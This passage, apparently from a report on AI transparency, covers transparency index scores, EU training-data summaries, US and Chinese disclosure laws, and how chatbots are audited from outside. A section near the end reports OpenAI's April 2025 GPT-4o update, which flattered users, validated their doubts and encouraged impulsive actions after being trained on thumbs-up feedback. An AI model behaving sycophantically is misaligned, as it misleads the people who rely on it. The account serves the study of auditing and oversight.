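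The way the team gathered information also put some companies at a disadvantage. In 2024 every company wrote its own report and could disclose new facts in it. According to the website of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the share of contacted companies that agreed to write one fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Reports that the researchers compiled scored about half as much as those that companies wrote, partly because the researchers could not find information that companies had never published, such as organisation charts. But secretive companies may also be less willing to write reports. On six indicators that depend on things anyone can find, such as downloadable weights or a change log, companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5.

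Several of these effects contributed to Mistral's 37-point fall. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and the team scored a model with downloadable weights the first year and a closed model the second.

The best evidence of a real decline comes from comparing a company's answers to the same question in both years. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but didn't name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data and the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training. OpenAI explained in its system card for GPT-4 how reviewers and software detected misuse and when it warned, suspended or banned users, but included far less about this in its card for o3. Meta published categories of restricted behaviour for Llama 2, including unqualified medical advice, but published nothing similar for Llama 4 and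 no technical report.

One of the listed losses is debatable. In 2024 Meta disclosed that it had used 16,000 chips of a particular type. In 2025 it disclosed the chip type and a total of 7.38 million hours of chip time, but lost the point because it did not disclose the number of chips. The total hours are arguably more useful for estimating how much computing the training took.

Several important companies became less open between 2024 and 2025, but the drop from 58 to 41 greatly overstates the change. The team does not appear to have published a 2026 edition by early December, so the latest scores describe models that companies have since replaced and are too early to show much effect from new disclosure laws.

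### Reasons for withholding information

Developers often cite competition as a reason for withholding information. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic said that the information was proprietary and that secrecy protected its competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google argued more specifically that rivals could work out its methods from a model's size and design, the amount of computing it had required, and a summary of its data.

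Google's argument is plausible for that combination of facts. The high scores of IBM and Writer do not refute it, because neither sells a leading model that rivals are eager to copy. IBM put the entire cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million. But competition is a poor reason for hiding how a company pays its data workers or enforces its usage policy. For environmental figures, Google's stated reason is that the industry has no standard method of reporting them. The indicators partly allow for this by requiring only one significant figure and crediting companies that explain what they cannot measure and why.

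Security is another common objection to disclosure. Google warned that details about training data could help attackers to poison it by planting material that corrupts a model trained on it. A list of exact sources might help an attacker, but a breakdown by language or subject seems unlikely to. The indicator that sounds most sensitive covers how companies protect their weights from theft. Eight of the 13 companies satisfied it, including Anthropic and Google, so they evidently did not think that this disclosure would make theft easier.

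Wan and colleagues suspect that lawsuits also explain some of the non-disclosure. Several developers face copyright claims over training data, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion in 2025. Publishing the results of risk tests could likewise help injured customers sue. These are weak reasons for the public to accept secrecy, though they may persuade a company's lawyers, because an author or patient with a valid claim needs this information.

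These pressures cannot fully explain the secrecy, because companies that face many of the same ones disclose very different amounts. IBM satisfied all 34 upstream indicators, while Midjourney and Mistral satisfied none. Where secrecy is justified, a developer could still show the information in confidence to an auditor or regulator.

### What a point proves

A point on the Index means that a company has given an adequate answer, but only an independent check can show whether the answer is true.

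IBM's score of 95 rests partly on claims that the scorers had to take on trust. Of the 12 points it earned for data acquisition, five depend on its statements that it used no data from its customers and acquired no new data from human workers. These facts are valuable if true, and it would be wrong to penalise IBM for them. However, IBM also listed a company called Scale among its sources of licensed data, and the Index's own guidance gives Scale AI as an example of a possible source of new human-made data. Both answers can be true if IBM licensed data that already existed, but a reader cannot confirm this from the report. IBM earned another of the 12 points partly by explaining that a contract forbade it to disclose how it paid one supplier.

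Some of IBM's answers are less informative than they look. It reported that 6% of the documents in its datasets were about health, but it counted them before sampling the data for training, so the share in the training data may be different. Its figure for computing power is for Granite 3.0, although the Index lists Granite 3.3 as the model it scored. The two versions may be closely related, but readers who see only the total score won't know about the mismatch.

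Effort and presentation also affect the scores. The team sent companies a sample answer for each indicator, and Wan and colleagues observe that almost all of IBM's answers follow the sample's format. CRFM also has partnerships with IBM and Google, which the researchers disclose and say did not affect the results. Readers can check a score against the published answer.

The Index also leads some companies that take part to disclose more. An earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies that had promised the US government to protect their models' weights had published nothing about how they did so. Wan and colleagues attribute the better result in 2025 partly to new disclosures made for the Index.

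### Who finds the documents useful

Even a true and complete document may not help the people who rely on a system. In Smith and colleagues' survey, users were much less satisfied than builders with current transparency practices. Only 29% of users had heard of or used system cards, compared with 73% of builders and 68% of policymakers, and the results for model cards were almost the same. Users who knew about system cards rated their usefulness at 69 out of 100, compared with 80 among builders.

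The sample limits how far these figures generalize. Smith and colleagues recruited 290 people through Prolific and 110 through their own professional networks, and acquaintances of AI researchers are more likely than most people to know what a system card is. About a third of the respondents lived in the United States and a third in South Africa, and all of them spoke English. The users all worked with generative AI in their main role, so awareness among the general public is probably lower than 29%.

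The researchers also asked which kinds of information people's usual AI tool offered. Many didn't know, including 121 respondents who could not say whether independent experts had audited it. The availability figures exclude people who didn't know, and some of the others may have answered "no" only because they had never looked.

In one of the survey's scenarios, users asked a chatbot about a headache that had lasted four hours. They chose the three features that would help them most from a list of 13. Sources were the most popular, at 74%, while only 6% chose public documentation, the category that includes system cards. A further feature, a statement of what the chatbot should and should not be used for, was chosen by 44%, compared with 12% when the question was about the location of the magnetic North Pole.

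Builders were given a different scenario, choosing a model for a customer-service chatbot. In that scenario, 77% picked at least one feature about how a developer builds or governs its model, such as audits or information about training data, compared with 56% in the North Pole scenario. A patient may therefore benefit from a system card she has never heard of, if the people choosing the model for her clinic's chatbot read it.

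## What the law requires developers to disclose

Most of the disclosures that the Foundation Model Transparency Index scored were voluntary, so OpenAI and Meta could drop some of them between 2024 and 2025. Lawmakers have since made some disclosures compulsory. The EU's AI Act imposes the broadest duties, California and New York have narrower laws, and China makes developers report mainly to the state. The law may entitle a patient, a start-up and a regulator to different facts about the same model.

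### Who gets what under the AI Act

The Act's main disclosure duties fall on any company that puts a general-purpose AI model (its term for a foundation model) on the EU market. The European Commission's online text of *Article 53* lists four of them. The company must keep technical documentation ready for national authorities and for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must give documentation to businesses that build the model into their own products. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content used to train the model.

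These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until a year later. Companies have until August 2027 to publish training summaries for models that were already on the market when the duties began. Developers who release a model's weights under a free and open licence must still publish the training summary, but they are exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

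Most of the detail is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Its transparency chapter includes a form that lists facts about a model and marks which types of recipient get each one. The AI Office can get the number of weights in the model to two significant figures, while national authorities and business customers get only a range. The figure for energy used in training, which few companies in the 2025 Index disclosed, goes to the authorities but not to customers or the public.

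Customers should receive their part of the form without asking, and companies that sign the Code promise to answer further necessary questions, normally within 14 days. Authorities have to ask for information, state their legal basis and request only what they strictly need. Signatories must update the form when the facts change and keep old versions for ten years after the model's release. The old versions could help an investigator find out what a model was like when it gave a patient bad advice. The Code only encourages companies to consider publishing any of this information.

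A start-up that builds a medical chatbot on OpenAI's model counts as a customer here, but a clinic that buys the finished chatbot does not, so the clinic relies on what the start-up tells it.

According to the European Commission's page on *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 21 organisations had signed the whole Code by September 2026, including Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties, but must find another way to show the Commission that they comply.

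The safety chapter applies only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk. They write a framework for assessing and limiting severe risks, as well as a report on each such model, and send both to the AI Office. They have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so the full documents may never become public.

### What goes into a training summary

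The public summary follows a form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). A company must publish the summary by the day the model reaches the EU market. If the company trains the model on further data that changes the answers in the summary, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

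The required detail depends on where the data came from:

- For free public datasets, the company names each one that makes up more than 3% of its public data of that type, such as text or images.
- For data licensed from rights holders, it states only that it has such licences and what type of data they cover.
- For other private datasets, it gives names only if they are already publicly known.
- For data from its own web crawlers, it names the crawlers and lists the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.
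- For users' data and text generated by other models, it answers yes or no and gives a short description.

The company does not have to disclose the proportions in which it mixed these sources. It reports the total amount of text in one of three bands. The middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so its upper limit is 10,000 times its lower limit. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* objects that the AI Office adopted the campaign group's categories of data but replaced its proposed precise sizes with these broad ranges.

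The list of domains also has a large gap. Common Crawl, a huge free archive of web pages, counts as a public dataset, so a company that gets its web text there instead of running its own crawler need not list any domains. A novelist whose website isn't on a company's list can ask the company whether it used her site, but the Commission only recommends that it answer. In the notice, the Commission defends these limits on the grounds that the Act requires only a summary and that companies are entitled to protect their trade secrets.

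### One model and three readers

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the EU on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's seven-page *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated the day before. OpenAI has signed the Code, so the Code's form shows what the other two readers can expect to receive.

| Training data | Citizen | Business building on the model | AI Office, if it asks |
|---|---|---|---|
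| Types of source | Ticked boxes with short descriptions | Ticked boxes | Ticked boxes and an account of how OpenAI obtained and selected the data |
| Amount of text | "More than 10 trillion tokens" | No right to more than the public | A figure to two significant digits |
| Public datasets | Common Crawl, and a general description of the rest | No right to more than the public | Further details, if necessary for its work |
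| Websites crawled | Types of site | No right to more than the public | Further details, if necessary for its work |
| Cleaning and filtering | Short statements, mostly about illegal content and opt-outs | A general description of how raw data became training data | The same description, plus checks for bias and unsuitable sources |

The business has a right to little more information than the citizen. The AI Office can get much more, but it must keep trade secrets confidential and does not check whether a company used a particular book. None of the three automatically gets a list of the works in the training data.

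Some of OpenAI's answers are useful. It names its crawler, GPTBot, so website owners can block it. It also names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic data, a point it had left unclear for o3 in the 2025 Index.

Other answers are harder to use. Where the template calls for a list of domains, OpenAI describes types of site, such as "legal and government resources". It does not specify which of Common Crawl's many editions it used. It says its own crawling ran from roughly March 2013 to May 2026, but does not explain how it could have begun more than two years before OpenAI existed. The template has "yes" and "no" boxes for whether the company has licensed data from rights holders, but OpenAI added a box marked "Other" and ticked that.

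The answers about user data are especially easy to misread. OpenAI ticked "no" for training on interactions with "the AI model" and "yes" for interactions with its other products, explaining that it may use ChatGPT conversations, depending on people's settings. Both answers can be correct because the model, GPT-6 Astra, had not yet been released. But a patient who read only the first answer would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had not trained the model on anybody's chats.

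### Do the summaries comply?

The duty had little visible effect on the largest developers at first. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that OpenAI and Google, which both released major models in the second half of 2025, published only very brief descriptions of their training data. A March 2026 Tech Policy Press article, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, suggested that companies were taking advantage of the year in which the Commission could not enforce the law.

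Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) turned the template into 242 questions for the first systematic study, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. The questions cover transparency, such as whether an answer is clear and complete, and usefulness, meaning whether a reader can find, understand and act on the document. One researcher scored each answer as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, and a second checked the scores.

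By January 2026, researchers had found only four summaries and a similar document from Microsoft, and none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. The best summary came from the Swiss public consortium behind the Apertus models, and scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document, for Phi-4, scored 33% and 25%. Asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft answered that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Its summary was not legally due until August 2027, because it had released Phi-4 in December 2024.

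The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where two of the three researchers work, has continued the count. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes the situation just after enforcement began. Its regularly updated web page, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models without one by 2 December. The approach of enforcement probably prompted many of the new summaries, but about a third of the models on the lab's lists lacked one in August, and slightly more than a third did in December.

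The largest American developers now publish summaries for many of their models, but of the 64 summaries the lab had graded, none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI or xAI earned more than a C+ for transparency or a C for usefulness. The summary for GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. All seven summaries with an A+ for usefulness came from much smaller organisations, including the Swiss consortium and the French company Pleias.

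IBM and Writer had the two highest scores in the 2025 Index, yet the lab could not find summaries for four of IBM's Granite models or two of Writer's Palmyra models. This suggests that a company can be open in general and still not publish the document the law requires. But the lab may have missed these summaries, since it found some of the others only by accident.

The grades are not legal findings. The researchers chose how much weight each question carries, and they deduct points when companies leave optional fields empty. They also cannot check whether an answer is true. Companies with less to explain can find it easier to get high grades. Bria AI scored 95% for usefulness in the first study partly because it trains only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data.

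In August, the lab found no company that listed the specific websites it crawled, although the template explicitly calls for them. This finding does not depend on the scoring. Later that month, the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with copyright rules and contacted those that had not published the form, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. OpenAI's September summary for GPT-6 Astra still did not list the websites crawled.

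### Labels for chatbots and generated content

Article 50 of the AI Act concerns people who encounter AI. A chatbot's developer must make sure users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Developers must also mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise them, as FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, explains. Organisations that use AI systems must tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric features. They must also disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest, though the text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

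These rules took effect on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 but did not change the substance of Article 50, as the law firm Goodwin explains in *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The main concession gave developers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. EU negotiators provisionally agreed to this delay in May, as the law firm Sidley reported at the time. The Commission has published guidelines on all these duties, and a separate code of practice covers AI-generated content.

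The notice helps people who might otherwise think a nurse was answering. It reaches every user while they are using the system, which a system card rarely does. But it doesn't include which model is answering or how often that model misses an asthma attack. The machine-readable marks help only people whose software can detect them, and taking a screenshot or rewriting the text may remove them.

### California and New York

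The American state laws concentrate on two subjects, catastrophic risk and training data.

| Law | Who must disclose | What they must publish | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million | A safety framework, and a transparency report for each model | Framework: yearly review, with changes online within 30 days. Report: with each new or substantially changed model | Took effect on 1 January 2026 |
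| AB 2013 (California) | Developers of generative AI systems released since 2022 and available to Californians | A summary of the training datasets | With each new or substantially changed system | Took effect on 1 January 2026; xAI sued to block it |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Large developers of the most powerful models | A safety framework, largely on the Californian pattern | On a similar pattern | Signed in December 2025 and then amended; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

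SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish documents like the system cards and safety frameworks that leading companies already published. They must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may remove trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what they removed and why. They must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but the public does not see these summaries.

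The law forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but enforcement depends on someone discovering such statements. It also defines a catastrophe narrowly, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice to one asthma patient at a time falls outside this definition.

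AB 2013 applies to many more systems. Developers must state, among other things, whether their datasets contain copyrighted material or personal information, whether they bought or licensed any data, and when they collected it. They need only provide a "high-level summary", and there is no official form for it. In December 2025, xAI sued California, arguing that the law would take its trade secrets and force it to speak. In March 2026, a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued.

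New York's governor signed the RAISE Act after agreeing with lawmakers to bring it closer to California's SB 53, so that developers would face similar duties in both states. The RAISE Act goes further in some respects, such as by setting a shorter deadline for reporting serious incidents. State AI laws face some uncertainty because President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge them in court.

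### China: disclosure to the state

Developers in China provide much of the same information, but mostly to officials. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. During an inspection, officials can require the company to explain the source, size and type of its training data, how workers labelled it and how the algorithm works. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, publishes lists of registered services, and an app must display the registration details of the model it uses. Citizens can therefore check that a chatbot has official approval, but they cannot see its security assessment.

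China's labelling rules, which took effect in September 2025, resemble Article 50 more closely. Companies must add visible labels to AI-generated content that could mislead people, and embed hidden labels identifying the service in the file. Platforms must look for these labels and warn users about suspected AI content. Under these rules, the public can learn that content is or may be AI-generated, and the authorities can trace its source.

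A Chinese company that sells its model in the EU must publish a training summary there. In August the AI Accountability Lab found only one from a Chinese company, MiniMax. By December it had also assessed summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent, with grades between D and C+. Chinese law does not require the companies to give these documents to users in China.

### Paperwork or a useful format?

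The AI Accountability Lab accuses most companies of trying to "box-tick their way out" of the EU's requirements. The summaries are good evidence for this. A novelist can learn from them that a company crawled educational sites or blogs, but not whether it crawled hers. The EU also requires more detailed documentation, but the AI Office sees it only on request. Under SB 53, companies write their own safety frameworks, so a cautious lawyer may well advise them to promise less.

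The best argument for a standard form is that it shows what a company has left out. OpenAI could have described GPT-6 Astra's training data in its own format without mentioning domains, and few readers would have noticed. Because the template has a field for domains, anyone can see that OpenAI did not list them, and the Commission can demand the list without first arguing about what "sufficiently detailed" means. Companies reporting under AB 2013 have no such field to fill in.

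A common format also makes comparisons possible. Maynard, a blogger who collected the summaries, could quickly see that Google, Meta and OpenAI had trained on images, audio and video, while the open laboratories in the collection had used only text. The broad size bands were less informative. Maynard also had to search for the documents, because nobody keeps a register of them and companies publish them in any file format they choose.

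Blankvoort and colleagues think the template should be stricter. It allows long narrative answers, which made the summaries difficult to score consistently, and they would prefer fields that accept only certain kinds of answer. A public register and a fixed file format would require very little extra work from companies, since they have to write the summaries anyway.

Some of the smallest developers wrote the best summaries, so cost is not a convincing excuse for the present quality. Small developers may have found it easier to be open because they relied on public or licensed data and had fewer lawsuits to worry about. Large companies will probably publish the list of domains they crawled only if the Commission insists, because better formatting won't remove their fear of copyright claims.

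## Testing a deployed model from the outside

System cards and training summaries come from the developer, but anyone with an account can test a chatbot without the company's cooperation by sending it questions and reading the answers. This is called query access. Testers can use it to measure how often a chatbot gives voters a wrong registration deadline, and whether it makes this mistake more often than it did last year.

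### How a repeated audit works

In *AI and Elections*, the American pro-democracy organisation States United tested how well ChatGPT and Google's AI Overview, the summary above ordinary search results, answer voters' practical questions. The researchers wrote a fixed set of questions, such as when a state holds its primary election, and collected many answers from both products. They checked the facts in each answer against the state's official election website, and recorded whether the answer was complete and whether it directed the voter to that website. They ran a second round a few months later.

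The wording of the prompts should stay the same between rounds, or auditors can't tell whether the chatbot improved or the questions got easier. Publishing the prompts lets other people repeat the audit, but it also lets a company tune its product to them, so keeping some secret is sensible.

States United collected 497 answers in its first round, in September and October 2025, and found factual errors in 6.9% of Google's and 8.2% of ChatGPT's. In the second round, in January and February 2026, it collected 402 answers and found no factual errors. But ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor, and only 39.4% of all ChatGPT's answers mentioned the state's election website.

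The fall in errors is too large to be chance, but better answers may not explain all of it. The first round covered three questions in six states, while the second covered a wider set of questions in only three states. Google also changed its product during the second round, and from about 2 February it often answered election questions with only a list of links, which cannot contain a wrong deadline. The published percentages imply that only about 160 ChatGPT answers and 81 written Google summaries were left to check for errors.

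Before this change, 55.6% of Google's summaries mentioned an official state site. Afterwards, none of the link lists did. The researchers asked Google's AI why the format had changed, and its answer included making AI search more profitable, among other reasons. States United treats this answer as Google's explanation, but a chatbot is a poor source on its maker's business decisions.

A later audit was less encouraging. In October 2026 the consultancy Dewey Square Group, working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, tested seven AI products on real voters' questions. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises a report by the American broadcaster NPR, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could have misled a voter, for example into missing a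 deadline. Claude was wrong about one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. The two audits used different questions, so their results can't show whether ChatGPT has got worse since February.

### The app and the programming interface

Researchers often test models through an API because it lets a program send thousands of prompts a day. Most people use the app or website instead, where the company adds its own system prompt and may add web search or memories of earlier conversations. The app can also display things that the model did not write. States United notes that Claude shows users who ask about elections a banner for TurboVote, a nonpartisan voter information service. A researcher using the API would not see the banner.

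In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) used APIs to put more than 12,000 questions about the US presidential election to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024. They acknowledged that testing the apps would have been more realistic, but the apps limited how many messages they could send, and they would have needed new accounts every day to stop earlier questions from influencing later answers. Even through APIs, the study cost $33,482, plus $11,300 in credits from OpenAI and Google. A university can afford this, but a local newspaper that wants to check chatbots before an election would have to ask far fewer questions.

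Test accounts can show how personalisation affects answers. The auditor gives one account a known history, asks the same questions from that account and a blank one, and compares the results. States United tried this with a Google account that had a history of visiting sites sceptical about elections. All 79 answers from this account came after Google had begun showing only links, so the researchers could not isolate the effect of the history.

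A simpler method is to state the user's identity in the conversation. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared conversations about abortion with two versions of xAI's Grok, using 50 conversations for each of five political identities. In February 2026, Grok 3 answered strongly liberal users in 23% of their turns and strongly conservative users in 1%. In July, the corresponding figures for Grok 4.3 were 29% and 16%. The gap narrowed from 22 to 13 percentage points, though the February conversations came from an archive and were not part of the study's registered plan.

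Donated conversations can show how a chatbot answers a real person whose account has months of history. They also give auditors realistic questions, with missing details and odd phrasing, to put to the next version of the model. Public collections of conversations serve the same purpose. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses one of them, WildChat, to study how people discuss politics with chatbots.

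### How many runs are enough?

An audit that finds no failures does not prove that the failure rate is zero. Suppose a chatbot fails in a share *p* of cases and each run is independent of the others. The chance that *n* runs in a row all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one at which this chance equals 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

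If an auditor runs a test *n* times and sees no failures, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 clean runs, the failure rate could still be 0.3%. If people ask the chatbot similar questions 100 million times, that rate would mean 300,000 failures. To rule out a rate above one in a million at the same confidence level, an auditor would need about 3 million clean runs.

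By the same rule, States United's error rate of 0% is compatible with true rates of up to about 1.9% for ChatGPT and 3.7% for Google's written summaries.

Detecting a change takes more runs than most people would expect. An auditor who wants to know whether failures have risen from a rate *p*₁ to a rate *p*₂ needs approximately this many runs in each round:

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

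Using 1.96 in the formula limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and using 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting a real change. The auditor then needs about 3,800 runs per round to detect a rise from 2% to 3%, but only about 140 to detect a rise from 2% to 10%. Small audits can therefore catch a chatbot that has become much worse, but they will usually miss a change of only a few percentage points or less, even if it affects many people.

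All these figures assume independent runs, which are rare in real audits. An auditor may reach 1,000 runs by asking 100 questions ten times each. If the chatbot gets a question wrong once, it will probably get it wrong again, so repetitions add less information than new questions would. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of repetitions per question and *ρ* measures how similar their results are, from 0 to 1. With ten repetitions and a *ρ* of 0.5, 1,000 runs give only as much information as about 180 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate when no failures are found rises from 0.3% to about 1.6%. ChatGPT Health's missed emergencies raise a similar problem because they came from only two clinical scenarios.

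The estimate of 300,000 failures also depends on how the auditor chose the questions, because it makes sense only if the public asks questions like those in the test. Running the same prompts more times cannot correct for a set that leaves out voters who have just moved to another state. Timing can also be a problem, since a thousand runs on one afternoon may all reach the same version of the product.

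### Changes that nobody announces

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task.

In their daily data from 2024, Cen and colleagues saw both gradual drift and sudden changes. They matched a sudden change in GPT-4o's answers on 2 October to an OpenAI update, but could not explain one on 3 September that affected several Claude and GPT models at once. Rival companies seldom update their models on the same day, so the cause may have been something in the researchers' set-up. Auditing several companies' models makes such a problem easier to spot.

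*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) used ordinary chat interfaces instead of APIs. Twice a day for 30 days before the 2026 midterm elections, Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations to score 40 decisions by recent American presidents and 15 possible reforms. The presidential decisions were months or years old, so sudden changes in the scores probably came from the chatbots. Three services changed during the month.

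| Chatbot | When | Change in its answers | What a user could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Six days in September | Comments about 16% longer; reforms rated as less contested | Nothing, except a different reply when asked for its knowledge cutoff |
| Mistral | From 27 September | Comments about three to four times as long; confidence about one point lower on a five-point scale | Mainly a renamed option |
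| Claude Opus 5 | Five days between 15 and 21 September | Share of presidential decisions scored as having no lasting effect rose from at most 2.5% to 8% or 14%, depending on the setting | Nothing |

Someone testing Opus 5 on 17 September would have seen its usual behaviour, but a day later would have found it much more neutral. Vasilyev picked out the unusual days after looking at the data, which can make noise look like a pattern. However, a comparison of all the days before 22 September, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5, with all the later days also showed significant differences on 11 of 12 measures. Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 did not change during the month, and Vasilyev does not know what caused the episode.

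The study also shows how an auditor can mistake a change in the test for a change in the chatbot. Every chatbot's answers differed more between consecutive days than within a single day. Vasilyev had changed the order of the questions from day to day but not within a day, and thinks this was the most likely cause.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered people and, by OpenAI's account, also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that users soon complained. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

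*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested the update. Its automated tests gave generally good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, a small share of users got the new version while others kept the old one, and those who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway because of the users' positive reactions.

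Those reactions were a poor guide because they had probably helped cause the sycophancy. The update had added an extra training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal probably rewarded flattery. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. The A/B tests then relied partly on the same sort of feedback, even though a person with a reckless plan may well give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that praises it.

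OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin". Three days after that first explanation, OpenAI published the much fuller account of its training and testing, which Willison welcomed, comparing it to a good report on a service outage. OpenAI promised to treat problems such as sycophancy and deception as reasons to block a release, to let some volunteers try new versions early, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

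Public complaints therefore got a model changed within days, without any regulator. But sycophancy is easy to notice when it is extreme and affects many users at once. A modest increase, or one that appeared only in conversations about medication, might have gone unreported for months. OpenAI's account also contains no figure for how much more sycophantic the model had become. If outsiders had put the same few hundred bad ideas to ChatGPT every week, they could have measured the change and checked whether the rollback fully reversed it. They would have needed to use the app, because ChatGPT ran a custom version of GPT-4o and an API test might have missed the problem.

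### Who marks the answers?

An audit's failure rate depends heavily on what the graders count as a failure. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers, according to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, but major accuracy errors in only 20%. Poor sourcing was more common, and was the main reason Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes an even wider gap in a study by Forum AI.

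| Audit | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| States United, early 2026 | A factual claim that was verifiably wrong | 0% |
| Dewey Square Group, October 2026 | An error that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| Dewey Square Group, October 2026 | Outdated or inaccurate information | 13.9% |
| EBU, 2025 | A major accuracy error | 20% |
| EBU, 2025 | Any significant problem | 45% |
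| Forum AI, May 2026, election questions | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Forum AI, May 2026, election questions | A failure on accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

The audits also asked different questions and tested different chatbots, so the table is not a ranking. But Forum AI's two figures describe the same answers, and a journalist could use either in a headline.

Graders' mistakes matter most when failures are rare. Suppose a chatbot fails in 1% of cases, and a grader catches every failure but also wrongly flags 2% of the good answers. The measured failure rate will be about 3%, and two thirds of the flagged answers will be the grader's errors. In an audit of 1,000 answers, a person can easily recheck the 30 or so that the grader flagged. Finding failures the grader missed is harder, because someone has to reread a sample of the answers that passed.

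Many auditors now use a language model as the grader because it is cheap, but the grader may also change between rounds. Auditors can solve this by keeping the old answers and having one grader mark both rounds together. In the Grok comparison, the researchers used only GPT-5.5 to grade both versions. The resulting July figures differ slightly from those in the main study, which used two AI graders.

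The EBU study was the second round of work the BBC began earlier in 2025. In its press release, the EBU (2025) called continued independent monitoring essential and said it was looking for ways to keep the research going. Professional journalists make good graders, but their time is expensive, so it is difficult to repeat such a study every month.

### Permission to test

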